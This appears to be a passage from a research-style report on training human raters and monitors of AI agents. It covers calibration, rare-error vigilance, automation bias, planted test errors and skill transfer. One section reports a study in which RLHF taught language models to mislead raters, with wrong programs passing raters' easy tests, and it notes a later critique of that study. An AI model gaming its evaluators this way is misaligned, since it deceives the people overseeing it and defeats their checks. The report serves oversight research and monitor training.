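Good discrimination is therefore very valuable wherever someone rechecks doubtful cases, but most of the gains in these trials came from calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), who had people judge slides of artworks, concluded that calibration and discrimination need separate kinds of training. Results were more encouraging in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a meta-analysis of 46 articles by Zhai, Yang and colleagues. Training improved people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones by about a third of a standard deviation, and by more on a measure that adjusts for how well they did the task itself. But the articles cover training as different as meditation and school lessons, so the average is weak evidence of what would work for raters.

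Better calibration without discrimination can cause trouble. Suppose a company rechecks every verdict below 80% confidence. If a rater learns to say 70% every time instead of 90%, the company will recheck all of that rater's verdicts instead of none, though the rater makes the same errors as before. A rater who misses half of all invented citations can also be perfectly calibrated about how often they miss them, but the missed citations still get through unless someone else checks.

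The feedback also depends on verified verdicts, which everyday rating work doesn't supply, and mistakes in the error bank are especially harmful here. If six of 100 verdicts in the bank are wrong, a rater who is right every time and states 95% confidence gets a Brier score about 0.054 worse. That is a bigger loss than the rater in the first table had from being overconfident on every answer, and this rater would get feedback to be less sure.

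Calibration is also harder to judge when errors are related. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that a certain style of reference is a sign of fabrication, and 50 outputs contain it. The rater may be right about nearly all of them or nearly none, and will look badly calibrated either way, even if 70% was a sensible judgement. A batch for confidence training should therefore mix many error types and sources.

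For most organisations, the best plan is to ask for a confidence percentage with every verdict during ordinary detection practice, which takes a few seconds, and to show each person their calibration curve after 100 to 200 verdicts. Anyone whose percentages are far off can do another batch. After that, training time is better spent on detection, because a formula can correct percentages that are consistently too high or too low, but an error that nobody suspects stays in the output.

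Extra training in judging their own confidence makes sense for people whose overconfidence stops them from using help. In Sieck and Arkes' experiments, participants could consult an equation that judged 77% of the jurors correctly. They rarely looked at it, judged less accurately than it did and were highly overconfident. The enhanced feedback reduced their overconfidence, and they then relied on the equation more and made better judgements. A rater who never opens the search tool because they already feel sure may need to see their own calibration curve before a lesson on checking citations will help much.

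## Keeping monitors alert when errors are rare

A monitor can do well in training and still miss errors at work, because errors are much rarer there. About half of the practice items are flawed, so trainees expect to find something. At work, a monitor may review a hundred harmless commands for every bad one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats this as an open research problem. According to its *Cognitive Science* agenda, nearly everything AI auditors see may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures.

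### Why monitors stop flagging

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are errors. A monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 80 of the 100 errors, but also 495 of the 9,900 sound actions. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. In training, where half the items were flawed, 94% of the same monitor's flags were correct. At work, six in seven flags interrupt someone unnecessarily, so the monitor soon learns to flag less.

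A monitor's hit rate can fall for two reasons that need different remedies. In the table, it drops from 80% to 56% in both cases.

| | As trained | More reluctant to flag | Worse at telling errors apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 56% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 56 | 56 |
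| Sound actions flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 99 | 1,683 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 36% | 3% |

More practice at recognising errors could help the monitor in the last column, but not the reluctant monitor, who can still recognise errors as well as before.

This reluctance can be reasonable. It avoids 396 unnecessary checks but lets 24 more errors through, which is worthwhile unless a missed error is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. An error that could delete a customer database is far worse than that. Managers should therefore tell monitors how bad each kind of mistake is. Otherwise, monitors will decide what to flag based on how often their flags turn out to be wrong.

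### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with X-ray images and simpler searches, such as finding a letter T among Ls. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which Wolfe and colleagues called the *low-prevalence effect*. In one simulated baggage search, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

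*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there". Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't reliably change. The researchers did not find that professionals resisted the shift better than novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

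The shift was about one standard deviation larger in people who learned after every item whether they had been right than in people who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this is because the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rare. A monitor who never learns the outcome might therefore begin to flag harmless actions.

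Practising on a realistic stream, where 1% of items contain errors and feedback is instant, could therefore teach people to stop flagging errors. Item-by-item feedback is safer in practice sessions where errors are common.

Habit also contributes to missed errors, since someone who has pressed "approve" two hundred times may press it again before taking in what they saw. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that letting people correct their last answer reduced the low-prevalence effect in an experiment. An undo button would be an easy way to let monitors do the same, provided the agent waits a few seconds before it acts.

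### Attention over a long session

In traditional laboratory tasks, people often start to miss signals after about 15 minutes. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, apparently because of such experiments. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested this limit at an airport over four months by letting 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their hit rate held steady through a session at low and average workloads but fell at high workloads, as screeners sped up. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study can't show what would happen if everyone had to continue for an hour.

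Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of test items at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Performance was stable at slower rates. People who monitor AI agents may likewise need a limit on approvals per minute more than a strict limit on session length.

Long sessions, like rare targets, seem to affect the criterion most. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, certified screeners examined 1,000 X-ray images over four hours. They detected fewer threats after the first hour and spent less time searching each image, but their sensitivity stayed the same.

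Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 decisions by 1,482 screeners. Hit rates fell over sessions of up to 25 minutes, and fell faster under a heavy workload. They were higher in a quiet remote room than at a noisy checkpoint. All these effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners, so at least for short sessions, breaks and quiet rooms can't replace choosing and training people well.

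### When an AI has already given its verdict

Many monitors work with a second AI that marks suspicious actions. If that AI is right 95% of the time, the monitor also has to catch its rare mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes these mistakes harder to catch.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to look for a T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. People were less likely to notice the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They were also much worse at finding a T the AI had missed than at rejecting a box around the wrong shape. Practice for monitors should therefore include many errors that the assistant failed to mark.

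Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also describes a trial in which erroneous advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is unknown.

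People aren't necessarily more likely to correct worse advice. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people predicted students' maths results with recommendations from a statistical model or another person. Those who were allowed to adjust the recommendations were less likely to change the ones with the largest errors, and made smaller changes when they did. This also happened with human advice, so trust in machines doesn't fully explain it. Participants also had little information beyond a short profile of each student.

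Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that whether people stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong depends on feedback. Students discussed four reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the third of four experiments, the model then argued against the correct answer each student had been most confident in.

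| Students who gave up their correct answer | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust the bad assistant when they got feedback. Without feedback, the difference that the assistant's record made, 38% versus 48%, could be chance. Even feedback didn't fully protect people on questions they were unsure about. In the first experiment, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them.

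Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. In ordinary monitoring, that evidence may arrive months later or never. Monitors therefore need feedback to learn when to distrust the AI, but when errors are rare, constant feedback makes them reluctant to flag. One way to avoid this is for the organisation to add errors itself and give feedback on those.

### Bursts of frequent errors

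Wolfe and colleagues tried interrupting a search for rare targets with a short block in which targets were common and people got feedback. For monitors, the procedure could look like this:

1. The monitor reviews live actions as usual, without feedback on each decision.
2. Partway through the session, the program switches to items from the error bank, half of them flawed.
3. After each answer, it shows whether there was an error and where.
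4. The monitor returns to live work, again without item-by-item feedback.

The burst works partly by changing how common people think targets are. They keep this expectation when they return to ordinary work, where nothing immediately contradicts it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 102 students looking for a T that appeared on 10% of screens. Some students saw a burst of 50 extra screens with feedback, half of which contained a T. Others saw 50 extra screens scattered through the session, all with a T and feedback. Both approaches raised the hit rate on the ordinary screens by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

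The benefit was narrow, however. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Adding only Ts helped them find more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os, and adding only Os had the reverse effect. In the third, eye-tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had added most often. The overall hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, mainly because people were more likely to look at the target, even though they didn't inspect more shapes before giving up.

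A monitor who sees planted errors only in database commands may look harder at database commands and no harder at anything else. The evidence for this comes from a study that used simple shapes with no features in common. The study leaves open whether varied examples of a broader category, such as weapons, would help people find other members of it. The planted errors should cover every error type in the bank, including those the monitor already catches.

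Reviewing an agent's action also takes longer than finding a letter. At a minute per item, a burst of 50 items would take most of an hour, so an employer would want to try shorter bursts first.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports mix test items into screeners' normal work. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener answers, the system shows that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it, and records the result. Under European rules, many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to remedial training, and those screeners must pass a test before they can screen again.

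Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports that adopted the system detected more threats than screeners at airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

An organisation first has to choose how many errors to plant. The next table assumes 1,000 real actions, ten of them errors, and a monitor who keeps an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

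| Planted errors added | Errors as a share of all items | Share of flags that are right | Margin of error on the measured hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 14% | cannot be measured |
| 20 | 3% | 33% | ±18 points |
| 100 | 10% | 64% | ±8 points |
| 200 | 18% | 77% | ±6 points |

Without planted errors, nobody knows how many errors the monitor missed, so nobody can calculate a hit rate. Planting twenty errors more than doubles the share of flags that are correct, but it gives only a rough estimate of the hit rate until results from several sessions are combined.

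About 2% of the images in Buser's airport study were planted. The share in Becker's experiments was much higher, at 17% to 25% of all screens, so those experiments don't show that a 2% rate would make people more alert. A low rate may still help show who needs more practice.

A trial reported in 2025 tested a similar idea on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US health system, with disappointing results. Over eight months, employees received simulated phishing emails in ten campaigns, and those who fell for one could be sent straight to training. Trained employees failed only about 2 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Ten campaigns were probably too few to change what people expected to find in their inbox. Employees were also busy with other work, whereas a monitor's job is to look for errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on an occasional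 test followed by a short lesson.

Monitors should know that the program plants errors and what the employer does with the results, but they shouldn't learn which items are planted until they have answered. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, though only for the target they planted most often. They still recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, so that people realise there was a target.

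Planted items can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners could learn to look for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons, and their hit rates would then overstate their skill. A planted bug written in a different style from the agent's own code would have the same weakness. Monitors might also dismiss a real alarm as another test.

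Finally, planted errors must not do any damage. In Buser's study, staff screened every bag with a planted threat a second time, and monitors' work needs equivalent precautions:

- The program should plant errors in a copy of the agent's work, so that a dangerous command can never run and the agent doesn't build on a false step.
- After the monitor answers, someone should review the original action, because the planted error may have drawn attention away from a real one.
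- Every planted item needs a hidden label, so that the organisation can remove it from training data and error statistics. With 20 planted errors per 1,000 real actions, an agent with a 1% error rate would otherwise appear to have a rate of nearly 3%.

### Letting trainees see the AI fail

Trainees can also see the assistant fail before they start work. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely. The experiment was too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

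Trainees have to recognise that the assistant has failed. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the students without feedback did not recognise this. In a sensible exercise, the trainee would decide whether to accept the assistant's verdict, then learn that it was wrong and which check would have exposed the mistake. The assistant should be right in most of the other exercises, because early failures can put people off an AI altogether, and a monitor who ignores a good assistant also misses errors.

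### What warnings achieve

The easiest way to keep monitors alert is to warn them that the AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several such warnings in a simulated medical task, in which participants decided whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten of one kind. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

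In the first experiment, with 175 students, the wording seemed to matter. On samples the AI got wrong, students made errors 13% of the time if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% of the time if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% of the time if they had read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on samples the AI got wrong from about 30% to 17%.

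The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without the AI.

| Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning barely helped while the AI was giving advice. People who worked alone found the task easy, but those with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples, whether or not they had been warned. Some kept repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was gone. The warning may have reduced this. Without the AI, the warned group was no longer reliably worse than the group that had never had it, but it wasn't reliably better than the unwarned group either.

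An organisation should still tell monitors how often the assistant is wrong, because doing so takes almost no effort. Telling them where it goes wrong would be more useful. Everyone in these experiments could tell dark cells from light ones, but none of the warnings identified which samples to check.

### Changing what monitors see

Training can improve monitors' sensitivity, and bursts can temporarily shift their criterion, but the criterion keeps shifting back as they return to ordinary work, where errors are rare. An employer can also change what work reaches the monitors. AISI expects automated filters to do the first round of checking and people to confirm any costly action that follows.

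Suppose a filter passes on 500 of the 10,000 actions, including 90 of the 100 errors. Errors then make up 18% of what the monitor sees. With an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor catches 72 errors and raises about 20 false alarms, so 78% of the flags are right. The reluctant monitor who reviewed everything caught only 56 errors. In practice there would be more false alarms, because sound actions that trip a filter tend to look suspicious. Nobody would review the ten errors the filter missed, so the monitor should also get a random sample of the actions the filter did not pass on.

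Adding a second person is another option, but an expensive one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases was no better for sensitivity than having two people screen the images. However, Becker and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. Similarly, one monitor could watch for data leaks and another for destructive commands.

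A different approach is to change the question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item on every screen that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect. The effect returned in another experiment, when people first picked an item and then decided whether it was a target.

Two monitors could divide these decisions. The first would pick the most suspicious action in every batch of 20, and the second would decide whether it was an error. For 10,000 actions, the second monitor would review 500, of which up to 91 would be errors if errors were spread at random. The second monitor would not see the remaining nine or so errors, because they would share a batch with another error. In the experiment where the effect came back, the same person made both decisions, so an employer would have to test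 whether dividing them avoids the problem.

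## Testing whether the skill carries over to errors nobody taught

Suppose a course raises the share of errors that raters catch from 50% to 80% for the types it teaches. How much this helps at work depends largely on the types the course leaves out, since no course can cover everything a model gets wrong. The table assumes that the taught types make up 30% of the model's real errors.

| | Share of real errors | Caught before | Caught after, if untaught types improve slightly | Caught after, if untaught types get worse |
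|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught types | 30% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Untaught types | 70% | 50% | 52% | 42% |
| All errors | 100% | 50% | 60.4% | 53.4% |

The true gain is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2, or about 10 points, in the better case and about 3 points in the worse case. A test with only taught error types would show a gain of 30 points in both cases. If raters ended up catching fewer than 37% of the untaught errors, they would catch fewer errors overall than before the course.

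### How practice can narrow what people notice

A model *overfits* when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, and people can overfit too. A rater who has studied thirty invented citations may mainly have learned what those thirty look like.

*Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (University at Buffalo, 2005) describes an experiment in which psychologists had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and scissors, with the same target images recurring from time to time. The volunteers' detection improved as the images repeated, but dropped sharply when unfamiliar targets from the same categories appeared. British aviation security had seen the same pattern in working screeners, whose scores rose steadily until somebody replaced the test images. Anyone looking only at the rising scores would have thought the screeners were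 getting better at finding weapons in general.

People may also stop looking once they have found something. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect, known as *satisfaction of search*, but notes that it matters less in baggage screening, since one weapon is enough to stop a bag. It matters more for raters, because if an answer contains an invented citation and a wrong drug dose, both need correcting. If every flawed practice item contains exactly one flaw, trainees learn to stop searching after they find it. Some items should therefore contain two or three flaws, and the program should score each one.

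Trainees also come to expect the mix of errors they practised on. An adaptive program can make this worse, because it gives people more of what they miss. The rater in the earlier example spent 43% of practice on citation errors, which accounted for only 20% of the model's errors. In letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, adding extra Ts helped people find Ts but not Os, which suggests that extra practice on one kind of error may not help people catch others.

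Finally, raters who are taught a list of known flaws may approve any answer that has none of them. Something like this may have happened to the people taught by Stringham and colleagues, who in a few subjects became much worse at anticipating the AI's failures. But training on errors can also make people too suspicious. Muhl-Richardson's team told people who had studied only dangerous objects to treat any unfamiliar object as safe, and they still wrongly flagged 38% of harmless bags.

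### When the model changes in response to its raters

Models are often trained on raters' verdicts, so a course for raters can eventually change the errors they face. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them of taught types, and its developers remove exactly the errors that trained raters catch. If the raters catch 80% of the taught types and 52% of the rest, 6 taught and about 34 untaught errors remain.

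The new model is much better, but taught types now make up only 15% of its errors, so the same course would raise a new rater's hit rate by about 6 points instead of 10. After another round, the course would add about 4 points. This can happen without any deception by the model, because removing the errors people notice leaves the ones they miss.

Worse, training a model may replace noticeable errors with unnoticeable ones and leave the total unchanged. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this in two small language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict human ratings, then adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave ten engineering and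 computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows the raters' hit rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| What the model did | What RLHF rewarded | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of such answers | 59% | 35% |
| Answered questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53% | 30% |
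| Wrote programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 70% | 52% |

The models barely became more accurate, though raters approved more of their answers. The programming results suggest how errors can move to where people don't look. In a pilot, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two easy ones. After this training, some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the later model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, but raters still judged it correct, while the earlier model's program passed 58% and failed the raters' first test. Raters also tended to look for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the later model made fewer mistakes of that kind.

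Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings was not given the passages. RLHF could therefore make the language model's answers more convincing, but could hardly make them more accurate.

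Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. In the rerun, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They still consider the underlying risk plausible.

Zhu and colleagues' AI raters also caught fewer wrong maths answers after preference tuning, though the drop was smaller. None of these studies first taught the raters to catch particular error types, so nobody has shown that a course for raters starts the loop. But the loop is likely enough that an organisation should retest its raters whenever the model changes.

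### What airport research found

Researchers have studied for two decades whether airport screeners' training carries over to new threats, and the results depend on how much the new threats differ from the old ones. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), had 16 people search X-ray images of bags for the same four knives over four sessions. Their hit rate rose from 71% to 80%. In a fifth session with four different knives, it was 76%, so roughly half of the gain carried over. False alarms stayed at 4% to 5%.

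Eye-tracking showed that when people looked at a knife, they recognised it 77% of the time in the first session and 89% in the fourth. But they failed to look at the knife about a third of the time, and this did not improve with practice. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain on new knives may have come from getting used to the task.

Two European airports later tried an adaptive program that makes the images harder as a screener improves. Screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week over six months. After three months, their sensitivity to objects in the training library had risen by 1.2 standard deviations at one airport and 1.8 at the other. For objects outside the library, it had risen by 0.9 and 1.2. Colleagues who used conventional courses improved by about 0.3 at one airport and not at all at the other.

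This is encouraging for adaptive training, but the adaptive program had a much larger image library than the conventional ones, so its advantage may have come from the greater variety of images. The testers also chose each new object to resemble one in the library. For AI raters, the equivalent would be catching an invented citation they hadn't seen before after practising on others, which is easier than catching a type of error the course never mentioned.

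The experiment closest to a test on held-out error types is in Gonzalez and Madhavan's *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli* (2010). It divided 36 students into three equal groups. One group practised on 400 bags, looking for five kinds of object: guns, knives, scissors, glass objects and metal tools. Another practised on the same number of bags but looked for only one of these kinds. The third had no practice. The next day, everyone looked for dangerous objects that belonged to none of the five kinds, such as oddly shaped pieces of wire. The table adds sensitivity, calculated from the group averages.

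| Practice | Hit rate in practice | Hit rate on new kinds | False-alarm rate on new kinds | Sensitivity (d′) on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds | 72% | 69% | 11% | 1.7 |
| One kind | 85% | 35% | 28% | 0.2 |
| None | – | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

The group that practised on one kind of error did better throughout practice, but then did no better on new kinds than people with no practice. Choosing between the two courses by training scores would have led to the wrong choice.

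With 12 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain. The students also had to use their own judgement about what counted as dangerous, so someone who had spent an hour looking for scissors may not have realised that a piece of wire counted. Raters normally know that any error counts, so narrow practice may harm them less than it harmed these students. Still, the result is a warning for adaptive programs, which can easily end up giving someone nearly all their practice on one error type.

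### What happens when the generator changes

Developers keep replacing the technology, which is a problem both for raters and for people learning to spot AI-generated faces. Most courses on spotting these faces teach visible faults, such as mismatched earrings, blurred glasses or misaligned teeth.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to either such a course or a five-minute coffee break. The fake faces came from two different kinds of generator. After the course, people caught somewhat more of the fakes, but they also called more real faces fake, so part of the gain may have come from people being more willing to answer "fake". Rehman and colleagues expect that people will need new guidelines as the technology changes.

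*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports a similar experiment, in which a short lesson on visible faults, with feedback, helped super-recognizers (people exceptionally good at recognizing faces) and ordinary people about equally. Afterwards, super-recognizers were right 64% of the time and ordinary people 51%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. Ordinary people had started below chance, so the lesson only brought them up to about chance.

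A different kind of course, described in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), has done much better. It directed people's attention to their overall impression of a face instead of its faults. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists the six qualities it used: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled on faces that weren't in the training. Comparison with a separate group that took the test twice without the course showed that practice alone didn't explain the gain.

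These qualities come from the way generators work. Scientific American explains that a generator builds a new face from patterns shared by millions of others, so its faces tend towards the average. Developers can fix a badly drawn earring more easily than they can fix this tendency, so Dawel and colleagues think their method may last longer.

They have shown that the training works on faces from StyleGAN, a family of generators older than many in use now, so the claim that it will last longer is still a prediction. James Dunn of UNSW Sydney, quoted in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, says that faces from the most advanced generators are no longer so easy to detect. The size of the gain may also be specific to faces. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about half or lower, and untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs that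 a face is human. They could already see the difference but misinterpreted it, which a course can correct quickly. Raters who miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph haven't noticed a difference that a course could teach them to reinterpret.

### A trial with held-out error types

A trial for AI raters could combine the best features of these experiments.

1. *Split the error types.* The researchers divide the types at random into two sets, A and B, keeping types with the same telltale feature together. Half of the trainees practise only on A and half only on B, and everyone is later tested on both. Each type is then taught to some people and held out for others, so an easy type can't create a false impression of transfer. McCarley and colleagues did the same with their two sets of knives.
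2. *Take a baseline.* Everyone judges flawed and sound outputs without feedback, marking where each flaw is.
3. *Assign people at random.* One group gets adaptive training, one gets a fixed course, and one does ordinary rating work without a course. The two courses take the same time and use the same error bank.
4. *Test with fresh items.* The test contains new errors of every type, sound look-alikes for each, and ordinary sound outputs. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* followed this rule with 124 working screeners, using 128 images, half with a prohibited item, and no item from the airport's own training system.
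5. *Wait and retest.* After perhaps six weeks without practice, everyone judges another fresh set.
6. *Change the model.* Everyone judges a random sample of outputs from a newer model, after experts have checked them. A random sample has the model's real mix of errors, so it measures the overall gain directly.

The group without a course is essential because raters can improve just by taking tests. Comparing the adaptive course with the fixed one shows whether any benefit comes from adapting to the individual or from practice with feedback.

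Suppose each test has 20 flawed outputs of taught types, 20 of held-out types and 40 sound ones. At three minutes per item, the test takes four hours. If raters' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing two groups of 100 people gives a margin of error of about 5 points on held-out types. If the measured rise were 2 points, the true change could be anything from a fall of 3 to a rise of 7. In the first example, that range would put the overall gain between about 7 and 14 points, even if the gain on taught types were known exactly. Reliably detecting a 5-point change on held-out types would take about 220 people per group.

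More raters can't make up for too few error types. Suppose the course's effect varies across held-out types with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four held-out types, the margin of error on the average effect would be about 10 points, no matter how many people took part. With ten types, it would be about 6. Splitting the types into two sets also helps, because every type is held out in turn.

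The researchers should decide in advance how they will read the results. The table compares trained people with those who had no course.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Taught and held-out types both improve, and false alarms stay level | People have become better at finding errors in general |
| Taught types improve, held-out types don't change, and false alarms stay level | The skill is narrow, and its value depends on how common the taught errors are |
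| Taught types improve and held-out types get worse | People have overfitted |
| Both improve, but false alarms rise too | People may only be readier to flag |
| The gains vanish within weeks | People need regular refreshers, or the practice was too concentrated |
| The gains vanish on the newer model | People learned cues specific to the old model |
| Adaptive and fixed training do equally well on held-out types | Adapting to the individual doesn't help transfer |

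The strongest evidence for adaptive training would be if, six weeks later, its trainees caught a larger share of errors than people who took the fixed course, both on held-out error types and on the newer model, without raising more false alarms. The clearest evidence against it would be if they did much better on the taught types but worse on the held-out ones.

Three groups of 100 people would spend 4,800 hours on the four tests alone. A company that can't spare that much time can still leave a few error types out of the course and test people on those. It can then compare trainees with colleagues who are waiting for the course, provided it decides at random who goes first.

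### What might help the skill carry over

The most promising remedy is to teach many kinds of error. The luggage experiment is good evidence for this, but Gonzalez and Madhavan describe the wider research as mixed. For example, varied practice has helped people learn to throw at targets at different distances, but other studies found that people did best when the test closely matched their practice.

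The number of examples of each kind seems to matter less. Novices who learned to recognise tumours on chest X-rays did about as well on new images after seeing 30 images six times each as after seeing 60 images three times each. If verified items are scarce, adding new error types to the bank may therefore be better than adding more examples of the types it already has. An adaptive program should also reserve some practice for every type. With ten types, it could guarantee each one 5% of the items and choose the other half based on the rater's mistakes.

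Another option is to mix error types within a session, which needs no extra items because it only changes their order. The evidence for mixing is harder to interpret because, in the luggage experiment, the group that practised on five kinds also had to look for all five at once. The benefit may have come from variety, mixing or both.

Raters could also learn a general checking procedure. McCarley's eye-tracking results are a good reason to teach one, because practice alone didn't make people search more thoroughly. A rater might list the claims that would do harm if wrong, look up each one, and keep checking to the end of the answer after finding the first error.

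There is little direct evidence for teaching procedures. Rehman and colleagues taught people to examine a face region by region, a method that had improved the matching of unfamiliar faces by 6% in earlier research. But they taught it together with the list of visible faults, so we can't tell how much the procedure contributed to the modest result. Fan and Chang's experiment offers some further support, because the students who evaluated whole drafts caught more errors of all three kinds, though the paper reports no drills on those errors.

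Teaching raters why an error happens, as well as its signs, might help them catch more kinds of errors. If they learn only that fake citations often have odd volume numbers, that cue will stop working once better models no longer make that mistake. Understanding that a model can compose a reference out of common names and phrases gives them a reason to check quotations, court cases and product codes too. The face course by Dawel's team is the best evidence for this approach, although it directed people's attention to qualities with a deeper cause and didn't rely on explaining that cause. Asher and colleagues' algebra experiment is less encouraging, because written explanations did no better than correct answers, and even the guiding questions didn't help with problems that required other skills.

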